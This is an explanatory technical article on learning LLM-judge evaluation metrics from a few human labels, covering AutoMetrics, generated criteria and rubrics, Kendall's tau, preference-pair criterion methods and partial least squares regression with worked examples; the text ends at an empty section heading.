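# Learning an LLM-judge evaluation metric from a few human labels by regression on generated criteria

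## Turning a few human ratings into an automatic measure of quality

Regression on generated criteria is a way to measure the quality of text from a large language model (LLM) when people have rated only a little of it. A language model proposes criteria that might matter to the raters and scores the rated texts on each one. A regression then finds the weighted combination of scores that best predicts the ratings, and that combination can rate new text without human raters.

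In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write descriptions of 100 Amazon products from product details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers then marked each description good or bad, and 51 were good. Common faults were excessive length and the inclusion of bad reviews in the sales copy, but the marks don't record the reasons for each judgment. A developer with these 100 marks might have to score thousands more descriptions, and do it again whenever somebody changes the prompt.

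Each mark is a *label*, one human signal about one output or pair of outputs. A rating on a scale and a programmer's decision to accept an edit are also labels. N is the number of labels available for fitting. A larger N would help, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that human annotation is slow and expensive, and that annotators disagree with one another.

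The usual substitute for a human rater is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. You and colleagues write it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being evaluated, C is the rest of the prompt (instructions, criteria, perhaps a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. A judge can score one output at a time or pick the better of two, and the two formats do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, yet fail to prefer the first when both are in the prompt. The judge's only inputs are x and C. These are mostly enough for evaluating a product description, but they may not be for a travel plan, since the text does not show whether a hotel has closed.

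The easiest option for the developer is a *holistic judge*, an LLM judge that gives one overall score from one prompt. For the product descriptions, *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the question "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" as a baseline. This needs no labels, but it relies on the model judging descriptions by the same standards as the graders, and the prompt doesn't specify that a quoted complaint ruins the copy. According to Li and colleagues, the wording of the prompt can also shift the scores.

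A developer can instead write the criteria down. A *criterion* is a plain statement of one quality an output may have, such as "uses an active voice", and a *rubric* adds a description of what each score level looks like. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) wrote nine questions about IT-help conversations, covering qualities such as naturalness and citation quality, and had GPT-3.5 answer each one separately. A small neural network then used the answers to predict user satisfaction. Its typical error was under half a point on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the uncalibrated judge. When they calibrated only the judge's overall score, without the other eight questions, the predictions improved but were still poor. So the separate criteria carried information that the overall score lacked, at least in that domain and with that model. However, the study had a lot of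 human input. Annotators answered all nine questions for each of 741 ratings, or roughly 6,700 answers, and researchers who knew the literature on evaluating dialogue wrote the questions.

It is also hard to know the criteria in advance. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build evaluators for a system that extracts well-known names from tweets, and found that grading changed the criteria. Two participants began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and some went back to change old grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It is a problem for rubrics written before looking at outputs, and it can also harm methods that learn from labels, because an early thumbs down and a late one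 may rest on different standards.

The remaining option is a *reward model*, a language model that developers train further on human labels to output a score. Nobody has to write criteria, because the model learns what the raters favoured from their labels. However, Ryan and colleagues say this typically takes thousands of labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training such models, contains 10,679 prompts with two rated responses each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). The developer with 100 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has about two orders of magnitude fewer labels.

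### The method in outline

Regression on generated criteria keeps the plain-language criteria but doesn't require the developer to know them in advance. A language model reads some outputs that people rated well and some that they rated badly, and proposes qualities that might separate the two groups. An LLM judge scores all N labelled outputs on each proposed criterion, which produces a table with one row per output and one column per criterion. A regression of the labels on those columns gives each criterion a weight, and the few criteria with the largest weights form the evaluator. This can work with so few labels because the judge can already read text, so the labels are only needed to set a few dozen weights.

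AutoMetrics, from Stanford University and American Express, is the fullest study of the idea, and *AutoMetrics* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It speaks of *metrics*, a metric being any procedure that turns an output into a number, and it has four steps:

1. *Generate* new metrics for the task, each of them an LLM judge with its own prompt.
2. *Retrieve* a candidate pool of k metrics from the new ones plus a bank of 48 existing metrics from the research literature.
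3. *Regress* the labels on the candidates' scores, and keep a selected set of n.
4. *Report* the selected metrics with their weights.

American Express' *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026) presents the final result as a breakdown of why a system performs well or poorly. For the product descriptions, one run selected four criteria: following the required format, having a strong call to action, using customer reviews, and avoiding mention of the product's weaknesses. The fifth metric was a judge whose prompt contained rated examples. The criterion about weaknesses addresses one of the two faults that Shankar and colleagues had found by hand, but no criterion specifically addresses the other, excessive length.

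### Standardised scores, data splits and Kendall's τ

Metrics come on different scales, so AutoMetrics standardises them before the regression. The standardised score, or z-score, is

z = (s − m) / d,

where s is the raw score, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that metric's scores. Say a judge scores conciseness from 1 to 5, with mean 3.2 and standard deviation 0.8. A raw 4 becomes (4 − 3.2)/0.8 = 1. For a reward model with mean −2 and standard deviation 6, a raw 4 also becomes 1. Both outputs sit one standard deviation above the average for their metric. Without this step, partial least squares (the regression that AutoMetrics uses) would favour whichever metric had the widest spread of raw numbers, and the weights would not be comparable.

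Ryan and colleagues divide each dataset into three parts. They generate criteria and fit weights on the training set, then use the development set to compare design choices, such as how many metrics to keep. They report final results on the test set and based no design decisions on it. The separation matters more than usual because they use the same training labels to propose the criteria and to weight them. With a few dozen candidates and a few dozen labels, some candidate will fit by luck. The smallest training sets hold 57 product descriptions and 37 travel plans, which leaves 43 and 35 outputs for development and test combined.

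To measure agreement with people, the study uses *Kendall's τ*, a rank correlation. Take every pair of outputs and check whether the metric and the human ratings put them in the same order. Then τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Here are five made-up travel plans:

| Plan | Human rating | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.1 |
| B | 4 | 4.6 |
| C | 3 | 2.8 |
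| D | 2 | 3.0 |
| E | 1 | 1.5 |

Five plans make ten pairs. The metric wrongly puts B above A and D above C and orders the other eight pairs correctly, so τ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, fully reversed orders give −1, and a metric with no relation to the ratings gives about 0. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.3 therefore means that the metric orders 65% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% by chance. Ryan and colleagues chose τ because it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed and gives a more conservative figure than the Spearman and Pearson correlations.

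A τ computed on thumbs up or down is not directly comparable to one computed on a 100-point scale, because tied labels can lower τ even when the metric makes no ordering mistakes. Suppose the person had given A and B a thumbs up and the other three a thumbs down. Only six of the ten pairs would then have different labels. The metric orders all six correctly, but the formula again gives 6/10 = 0.6. (A common variant, τ-b, partly corrects for ties and gives 0.77.) In the full set of product descriptions, 51 × 49 = 2,499 of the 4,950 pairs have different labels. A metric that placed every good description above every bad one would score 0.50 by the plain formula, or 0.71 by τ-b if it never gave two descriptions the same score.

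Chance also has a large effect on results from small test sets. With 20 outputs, no ties and no real relation between the metric and the ratings, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.16 and falls above 0.3 or below −0.3 about one time in fifteen.

### The five datasets

Ryan and colleagues test AutoMetrics on five datasets that already had human labels. For two of them, the bank of existing metrics includes some designed for the same task. The other three represent new applications for which no one has designed a metric.

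| Dataset | Output | Size | Label | Purpose-built metric in the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | Simplified sentence | 360 | Score from 1 to 100 | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot response | 20,324 | Helpfulness on five levels | Yes |
| EvalGen | Product description | 100 | Thumbs up or down | No |
| RealHumanEval | Code suggestion | 5,204 | Accepted or rejected | No |
| CoGym | Travel plan | 72 | Rating from 1 to 5 | No |

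The labels differ in more than their scale. SimpEval comes from Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *LENS*, who collected over 1,000 ratings for the 360 sentences, or about three per sentence, which should average out some individual taste. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated four attributes besides helpfulness. (Their guideline for helpfulness runs from 0 to 4, where Ryan and colleagues list 1 to 5. This makes no difference to τ, which depends only on order.)

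*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 programmers work with seven models through autocomplete or chat. Each label is based on what a programmer did with a suggestion, and programmers may turn down good code for reasons that aren't visible in the code. In *Collaborative Gym* (CoGym, 2024), people with actual trips to plan worked with an AI agent and then rated the outcome, so each label reflects one traveller's view of one trip. 72 such labels are unlikely to define a general standard for travel plans.

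### Earlier methods

Generated criteria and fitted weights had each been used separately before AutoMetrics combined them. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) fits weights to human scores, but only for existing metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. It rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1, then learns how to combine them using either Bayesian optimisation or XGBoost. Bayesian optimisation finds weights for a simple weighted sum by trying some, modelling how agreement with the human scores depends on them, and using that model to choose which to try next. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, can also capture interactions between metrics. To limit computation, *MetaMetrics* trains the XGBoost version repeatedly, drops the least important metric each time, and returns the version that did best in cross-validation.

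Their results on news summaries show the limits of this approach. The best combination of older metrics reached an average τ of 0.210. With LLM-based metrics in the pool, the figure rose to 0.447, but one of those metrics, a GPT-4 judge called G-Eval, scored 0.422 on its own. Weighting helps a little, but the choice of metrics matters much more, because regression can't recover a quality that none of the metrics measures.

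EvalGen, the tool for which Shankar and colleagues graded the product descriptions, does generate criteria. GPT-4 suggests them from the developer's prompt, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge, while the developer grades a sample of outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades by failing bad outputs and passing good ones. On the product descriptions, it used 16 grades to choose four checks, which together caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones. SPADE, an earlier system in which no human edits the criteria, used all 100 grades and nine checks, and caught 49% of the bad descriptions while failing the same share of good ones. The human editing clearly helped, but EvalGen doesn't weight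 its criteria. It treats a thumbs up as a pass on every criterion, so it cannot learn that one fault matters more than another.

Other work from the same period chose and combined criteria differently. Hashemi and colleagues, whose paper first came out in 2024, wrote the questions themselves and used human ratings to learn how to combine the answers. In *HD-Eval* (2024), a model splits broad criteria into a hierarchy of finer ones, and human preferences guide how to aggregate and prune them. In DnA-Eval, which Ryan and colleagues use as a baseline, a model names three dimensions and assigns their weights without human labels. In AutoMetrics, the model that generates the criteria is shown which outputs people rated high and which low, and a regression on the same ratings sets the weights.

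## Where the candidate criteria come from

AutoMetrics gets most of its candidate criteria from one prompt. Ryan and colleagues give a language model a task description, some outputs that people rated high and some they rated low, and ask it for "axes of variation" that could explain the difference. The model returns a fixed number of axes, most important first, each with a name and a one-sentence explanation.

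One axis for the product descriptions was "Avoidance of Weaknesses". According to its explanation, good examples leave out the product's drawbacks, while bad ones hedge or mention flaws such as "may clog pores". AutoMetrics turns an axis like this into a metric by placing it in a second prompt with the task description and the output to be scored. The judge gives the output a whole-number score from 1 to 5 without seeing its human rating.

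The first prompt compares two groups of outputs that respond to different inputs, such as descriptions of different products, which is a weakness with small samples. If several of the low-rated descriptions happen to be about skin cream, the model could propose an axis that has more to do with skin cream than with good copy. The regression may not correct this, since it uses the same training labels.

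### Forms of generated metric

A single criterion scored from 1 to 5 is the simplest kind of generated metric. Ryan and colleagues compared it with seven others.

To make a rubric, the model also writes a description of each score level, again with high-rated and low-rated outputs in the prompt. For the product descriptions, the rubric on customer reviews gives a 5 only to descriptions with one or two specific, authentic quotations. A description gets a 1 if it has no reviews, has five or more, or includes negative ones. This is much more precise than the name of the axis, "Customer Review Integration". But the extra detail can tie a metric to the examples it came from. One rubric for travel plans mentions eating KFC at Christmas in four of its five score levels, which suits a December trip to Japan, but the same dataset includes trips to Hong Kong and Kauai.

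A variant gives the rubric to M-Prometheus-14B, a model that its developers trained specially for grading. G-Eval, the method behind the GPT-4 judge that did well on news summaries, instead has a model write numbered evaluation steps for each axis. It then uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the five possible scores:

ŝ = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5).

If the judge assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the output gets 3.6, so two outputs that would both have rounded to 4 can receive different scores. The last of the low-compute forms is code. A model writes a short Python function for the axis, AutoMetrics runs it on a sample, and if the function fails, a model gets one attempt to repair it.

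Three other forms take more compute and learn from the ratings directly. For an example-based judge, AutoMetrics sorts the rated outputs into five groups from worst to best and fills the judge's prompt with examples drawn evenly from each. It tries five random draws and keeps the one that brings the judge's scores closest to the human labels on the training set. For a prompt-optimised judge, the program MIPROv2 rewrites the instructions and generates informative examples. One optimised prompt for code suggestions tells the judge that the code is for mission-critical software such as medical devices, and asks it to look for leftovers from an old version of Python. For the third form, AutoMetrics fine-tunes ModernBERT-large, a small language model, to predict the rating from the text without a judge.

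The comparison used two judge models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A task is one rated quality in one dataset, such as the fluency of simplified sentences. The figures are Kendall's τ with human ratings on validation data, averaged over tasks. The middle column averages the Qwen3-32B results over only the 12 tasks that GPT-4o mini also judged.

| Form of metric | Qwen3-32B, all 31 tasks | Qwen3-32B, 12 shared tasks | GPT-4o mini, 12 shared tasks |
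|---|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | 0.281 | 0.413 | 0.426 |
| Rubric | 0.263 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Rubric, Prometheus judge | 0.276 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| G-Eval | 0.206 | 0.338 | 0.411 |
| Generated code | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| Rated examples | 0.323 | 0.420 | 0.379 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| Fine-tuned small model | 0.108 | 0.184 | 0.184 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's large lead over the other judge in the first and last columns comes from the choice of tasks. The fine-tuned model uses neither judge and has identical results on every shared task, yet its average also rises between those columns, from 0.108 to 0.184. On the shared tasks, the two judges perform almost equally well with single criteria.

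There are also fewer independent results than the number of tasks implies. EvalGen's results for its second dataset, of medical texts, match those for the product descriptions to the third decimal place, including the margins of error, for every form and both judges. Two different datasets would not produce identical results, so one row is presumably a copy of the other and the pair should count as one piece of evidence. Leaving one out does not change the order of the forms for GPT-4o mini. The Prometheus average covers only 21 of the 31 tasks. On those 21, single criteria average 0.315 and Prometheus averages 0.276.

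No form is best on every task. With Qwen3-32B, single criteria reach 0.343 on the product descriptions, and the example-based judge reaches only 0.145. On the helpfulness of chatbot responses in HelpSteer2, the example-based judge scores higher, with 0.293 against 0.217. Some averages depend on a single odd result. On one data-analysis task, the example-based judge scored 0.890 with Qwen3-32B and exactly zero in all five runs with GPT-4o mini, which is what would happen if it gave every output the same score. Without that task, its GPT-4o mini average would be 0.414 instead of 0.379.

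AutoMetrics therefore generates a mixture of 17 metrics by default: 10 single criteria, 5 rubrics, 1 example-based judge and 1 prompt-optimised judge. It makes only one of each optimised judge because they take many more model calls to produce.

The default mix has no generated code. Code is poor at judging most qualities, but it can count, which helps in measuring verbosity. On the verbosity ratings in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, generated code scored 0.290, compared with 0.252 for rubrics and 0.193 for single criteria. It also scored higher than both on complexity. Leaving out generated code may be one reason the run on product descriptions selected no criterion about excessive length.

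### The bank of existing metrics

AutoMetrics adds published metrics to the 17 generated ones. Ryan and colleagues built their bank of 48 published metrics mainly from a survey by Schmidtova and colleagues, who found 283 different automatic metrics in 110 papers on text generation. The bank includes the most popular of these, several more from common software libraries, and eight recent additions, four of them reward models. Twenty-nine of the 48 compare an output with a reference text. Only SimpEval has reference texts, so the other four datasets can use only the remaining 19 metrics, which include readability formulas, toxicity classifiers and the reward models.

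Running every metric on every labelled output would take a lot of computation, so AutoMetrics first searches for relevant ones. Each metric has a *metric card*, a short document that describes what it measures, how to run it, when to use it and how it can fail. The card for BLEU, for instance, lists creative writing as a use to avoid. AutoMetrics uses the task description as the search query. ColBERT, a search model that matches the individual words of a query to those of a document by meaning, shortlists cards. A language model then ranks the shortlisted metrics by relevance, based on their cards.

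To test this, Ryan and colleagues ran every metric in the bank on their development data to find which ones agreed best with people. They then compared how well seven search methods found those metrics. ColBERT followed by a language model came first in 14 of 16 comparisons, but its top ten results contained only about half of the best metrics (52% with Qwen3-32B and 57% with GPT-4o mini). A metric's description is evidently a weak guide to whether the metric will predict a particular group's ratings.

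This matters less than it might because the default candidate pool is large, at k = 30 metrics. A dataset without reference texts has only 17 + 19 = 36 metrics to begin with, so the search removes just six, and the choice among the remaining 30 depends on the labels.

Across 25 runs with Qwen3-32B, five on each dataset, AutoMetrics selected 125 metrics, of which 103 were generated and 20 were reward models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the bank could shrink to a few reward models and other model-based metrics. That seems reasonable for tasks like these, but the runs don't test the older metrics fairly, since those that need a reference text were eligible only on SimpEval.

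In the published example from SimpEval, the method selected four generated metrics and ParaScoreFree, a measure of paraphrase quality. It selected none of the bank's metrics for text simplification, although they were available. In one of the generated metrics, the judge rates readability using formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which the bank already includes as code that would calculate it exactly.

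### Criteria from preference pairs

Other researchers generate criteria from preference pairs, in which a person chose between two responses to the same prompt. This avoids the skin-cream problem because both responses are about the same subject. But somebody has to collect the pairs, and a product with a thumbs-up button produces ratings of single outputs instead.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 pairs of responses from each of four datasets. For every pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the responses differ. Most of these repeat one another or concern only one prompt, so the method merges them. It converts each criterion to a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors, and asks a model which members of each group measure the same thing. Two criteria may merge only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Factual accuracy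 about biology and factual accuracy about SQL, a database language, therefore stay separate despite their similar wording. A model then writes one new criterion to replace each merged set, and the process repeats.

On UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses, three rounds of merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. Five candidates per pair would make 5,000, so the 3,151 were probably counted after some earlier clean-up. Only 40 of the 711 summarised at least ten original candidates. From those 40, the method picked about 20, balancing how many candidates each one summarised against how much it differed from those already picked. Typical criteria in the final list are "avoid factual errors" and "lead with primary content". The merging isn't perfect, since the list includes one that demands exactly three bullet points under each category, which must have come from one or a few particular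 prompts.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that needs far fewer preference pairs. A model proposes criteria that might explain the preference in one pair, and a judge applies them to that pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This check removes criteria that sound plausible but don't lead the judge to the right response even on the pair they were written to explain.

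The method then compresses the pool by choosing criteria that cover as many different meanings as possible. Let R be the chosen set, E the matrix whose columns are the vectors of its criteria, and ε a tolerance. The *coding rate* is

C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|)),

which grows as the vectors point in more varied directions. At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises C the most, and it stops when the gain becomes too small. Suppose ε² = 0.5 and all vectors have length 1. One criterion gives C = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.55, while adding an unrelated criterion (a vector at right angles) raises it to ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. So duplicates are worth nothing, however often they turn up. PReMISE treats repetition in nearly the opposite way, as a sign that a criterion matters.

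The process settled after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria, which a model then organised under five headings. With these criteria in its prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the preferred response 80.91% of the time on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. That was about 6.5 percentage points higher than without them.

Variety has a drawback, though, because criteria that are unlike all the others often concern a single prompt. When Roy and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric on their own data, one of its criteria was about retrieving the previous and next film from a particular database, and another was about a paper on the board game Hex. On UltraFeedback, the average Auto-Rubric criterion applied to 3% of prompts, compared with 58% for PReMISE. A regression would get little from such criteria. If a criterion doesn't apply to 97% of outputs, its column is nearly constant, and 100 labels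 would include about three informative cases. Xie and colleagues argue that such details still help a judge, because it can reason from them by analogy.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts more work into comparing the responses. A model first examines each response separately on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety, and must support each point with quotations. For example, if the user asked for no Python code, it quotes that instruction and the code that violates it. A second model reads both analyses and writes a short list of criteria that explains the preference. Like Auto-Rubric, the method keeps a list only if a judge using it picks the response that people preferred.

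They added the extra step because they think simpler prompts produce too many criteria. In an existing dataset of generated criteria, most examples had at least seven. Liu and colleagues deleted some at random and retrained their reward model, and its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. They take this as evidence of redundancy. It could also mean that the reward model hardly used the criteria, since it could still read the responses.

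CDRRM writes a new list for every prompt, so its criteria can't go straight into a regression, which needs the same columns for every output. But the quotations could also be useful in AutoMetrics, where the model proposes axes without having to point to evidence in the rated outputs.

### Separating outputs and predicting preference

A criterion can reliably distinguish two responses but be useless for predicting which one people prefer. Length is the usual example. A model asked to list differences between two responses will often mention length, because it nearly always differs, but people want a longer answer in some cases and a shorter one in others. Roy and colleagues point out that length or brevity can separate many pairs while matching people's preference only about half the time.

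Xie and colleagues define two measures that keep these properties apart. *Coverage* is the share of pairs on which a criterion produces a verdict rather than a tie. *Precision* is the share of those verdicts that match the human choice. Here are two criteria on 100 made-up pairs:

| Criterion | Verdicts | Correct | Coverage | Precision | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 90 | 47 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 4 |
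| Fewer factual errors is better | 30 | 27 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 24 |

The length criterion has three times the coverage of the criterion about errors, but the one about errors is much more useful. If C is coverage and P is precision, the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones is C(2P − 1), which is 0.04 for length and 0.24 for errors. This is the same calculation as Kendall's τ, restricted to the pairs that people compared.

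PReMISE's first list favours criteria that many pairs produced, which is closer to rewarding coverage than precision. As a result, the list from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, includes two criteria that conflict when a user's premise is false. Under one, a response should accept the user's premise without challenging it, and under the other, it should correct misconceptions in the first sentence. Both presumably explain some human choices.

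Roy and colleagues therefore add a selection step that uses the labels. They score both responses in each pair on the criteria that summarise many original candidates (40 of the 711 on UltraFeedback). They keep a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies, and delete the rest without rewriting them. With the new list in the prompt, judges correctly predicted 68.6% of held-out preferences, up from 65.0%, averaged over four datasets, three judge models and two prompt formats.

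Both lists have about 20 criteria, so the gain comes from which criteria are on the list and not from having more of them. But it is less impressive beside a judge with no list at all. These are the average accuracies when the judge reads the whole list and gives one verdict:

| Judge model | No criteria | PReMISE, before selection | PReMISE, after selection | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
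| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

The unselected criteria made every judge worse, and selection reversed most of the decline. The results for Auto-Rubric are similar. Its criteria rarely apply to the prompt, yet judges given them do about as well as judges given none, probably because they score as they would without criteria.

The gain is also uneven. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 82.7% on UltraFeedback, but by only 1.0 to 1.8 points on the other three datasets. Xie and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as a synthetic dataset that GPT-4 scored. If so, the largest improvement was in predicting another language model's preferences. For human preferences, the evidence supports a gain of about one or two points.

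In these tests, the judge can ignore the list. Roy and colleagues also ran a test closer to AutoMetrics, in which a judge scored both responses on each criterion and a logistic regression predicted the choice from the score differences. Accuracy was 66.5% with the first list and 68.5% with the selected one. The improvement is smaller here, as expected, because a regression can already give a weight near zero to a criterion that sometimes favors the chosen response and sometimes the other.

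A regression can also use a criterion that consistently predicts lower ratings, by giving it a negative weight. AutoMetrics allows this only for existing metrics, such as a word count. It removes any generated metric with a negative weight, on the grounds that the model wrote it to describe something good. This protects against some accidental correlations, but it can also discard real information. If the model proposes "conciseness" and the raters prefer long answers, the conciseness scores would predict the ratings well with a negative weight, but AutoMetrics would remove the metric.

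## Fitting the criteria to human labels by regression

Once a judge has scored the labelled outputs on every candidate metric, the next step is to use the scores to find a weight for each metric. If the raters had awarded points for each criterion and added them up, the weights would be easy to work out from the totals.

### Recovering point values from graded exams

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, solved a problem of this kind. They had 1,240 students' answers to four college chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had marked which of six to eight criteria each answer met and given it a total score, but the data didn't include how many points each criterion was worth. For each question, Rao and Callison-Burch fitted

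score − adjustment = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer met criterion j and 0 if it didn't, wⱼ is the criterion's point value, and the adjustment is any manual change that an assistant made to the score. They used ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

All the weights were close to 1 or 2. For example, a full explanation of how potential energy relates to ionisation energy was worth 1.97 points, and a partial one 0.99. On three of the four questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variance in scores.

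On the other question, about hybrid orbitals, R² was only 0.542, yet the weights were the closest to whole numbers, all 1.00 or 2.00 to two decimal places. Thirteen answers had received the full 9 points with no criterion marked as met, because the assistants had graded them as a whole. The equation predicts zero for such answers whatever the weights are, so they can't influence the weights, but their large errors still lower R². By a rough calculation, these errors alone would bring it down to about 0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch also attribute the low R² to manual adjustments to 51 answers, although their equation already subtracts those adjustments.

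AutoMetrics has a much harder problem than the exam did. The exam had real point values to recover, with about 300 answers per question to estimate at most eight weights. The assistants who scored the answers had also marked the criteria. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked the criteria instead, guided by five graded examples, it agreed with the assistants on 80.7% of decisions. In AutoMetrics, the raters never added up points, a language model supplies most of the scores, and the smallest training set has 37 travel plans for up to 30 metrics.

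### Why ordinary least squares fails

Let X be the table of standardised scores, with N rows (the labelled outputs) and k columns (the candidate metrics). Let y be the vector of N human labels after subtracting their mean. A vector of weights b gives the predictions Xb, and least squares minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared errors. The solution satisfies

XᵀX b = Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The entries of XᵀX measure how much each pair of metrics overlaps, and the entries of Xᵀy measure how closely each metric follows the labels.

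Solving for b requires inverting XᵀX, which is impossible when k is N or more. Infinitely many solutions then exist, and normally all of them reproduce the training labels perfectly, however poor the metrics are. A pool slightly smaller than N is not much better. With 37 outputs and 30 columns of random numbers, least squares would on average explain 30/36, or 83%, of the variance in the labels. For datasets of up to 100 outputs, Ryan and colleagues' package leaves out the bank of existing metrics by default. That cuts the pool to 17, but 17 random columns would still explain 47% of the variance on average for the same 37 outputs.

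Overlap between metrics makes their weights hard to estimate even when N is large. If two judges give identical scores, weights of 1 and 0 produce the same predictions as weights of 0 and 1, or of 100 and −99, so the labels can't determine which weights are right. Real judges rarely give identical scores, so the solution is usually unique, but overlap still makes it unstable. If two standardised metrics have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the overlap, or 3.2 times at r = 0.95.

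The chapter *Partial Least Squares Regression* in the textbook All Models Are Wrong uses least squares to predict car prices from nine features. The coefficient is −230 for each extra mile per gallon in the city and +980 for each extra mile per gallon on the highway. Cars that are economical in the city are usually economical on the highway too, so the opposite signs make little sense. The city coefficient has a standard error of 333, so it could easily have come out positive.

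Generated criteria are especially likely to overlap because a model writes them all from the same rated examples and because AutoMetrics generates both single criteria and rubrics.

### Partial least squares with one component

Ryan and colleagues chose partial least squares (PLS) because it still works when there are more metrics than labels and when the metrics are highly correlated. PLS first combines the metrics into one score, then fits the labels to that score.

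The combined score is t = Xw, where w is a vector of k weights. PLS chooses w to maximise

cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1.

The covariance is positive when outputs with a high combined score tend to have high labels. The length of w needs a limit because doubling every weight would double the covariance.

The solution takes only a few lines. Since the columns of X and the labels all have mean zero, the covariance is wᵀXᵀy/N. Write c for the vector Xᵀy. The problem is then to maximise (wᵀc)² over vectors of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (wᵀc)² can't exceed ‖w‖²‖c‖² = ‖c‖², and it reaches that limit only when w points along c. Therefore

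w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.

(The opposite vector, −w, does equally well and leads to the same predictions.) The second step is an ordinary regression on the single variable t:

β = tᵀy / tᵀt, and ŷ = βt.

Adding back the mean label puts the predictions on the original scale. The formula doesn't require inverting a matrix, so it can be computed for any k and N.

### A fit by hand

Here are the same five made-up travel plans that illustrated Kendall's τ, now with scores from three generated metrics. Two of the metrics judge how well a plan covers local culture, one as a single criterion and the other as a rubric.

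| Plan | Human rating | Culture criterion | Culture rubric | Realistic timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The standardised scores for the culture criterion are therefore 0.71, 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, and the ratings minus their mean are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

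1. Multiply each column of standardised scores by the ratings and add up. This gives Xᵀy = (6.36, 5.66, 3.54).
2. Divide by the length of that vector, √(6.36² + 5.66² + 3.54²) = 9.22. The weights are w = (0.69, 0.61, 0.38).
3. Compute the combined score of each plan. For plan A, it is 0.69 × 0.71 + 0.61 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.71 = 1.19. The others are 1.57, 0.11, −0.49 and −2.39.
4. Fit the ratings to the combined score. Here tᵀy = 9.22 and tᵀt = 9.84, so β = 0.94.

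The predicted ratings are 4.12, 4.47, 3.10, 2.54 and 0.76. The last is below the bottom of the scale, which can happen with any linear formula. The order is right except that B comes above A, so τ is 0.8.

Now suppose plan C had received a 2 and plan D a 3, a small change of the kind that another traveller might easily have made. This is what happens to the coefficients under each method, in rating points per standard deviation of the metric (for PLS, these are βw):

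| Metric | Least squares | Least squares, C and D swapped | PLS | PLS, C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture criterion | 0.88 | −0.53 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Culture rubric | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Realistic timetable | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

With least squares, the culture criterion's coefficient goes from the largest to negative, although its scores still correlate at 0.8 with the ratings. With PLS, the coefficients change only modestly.

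### What the formula implies about overlap

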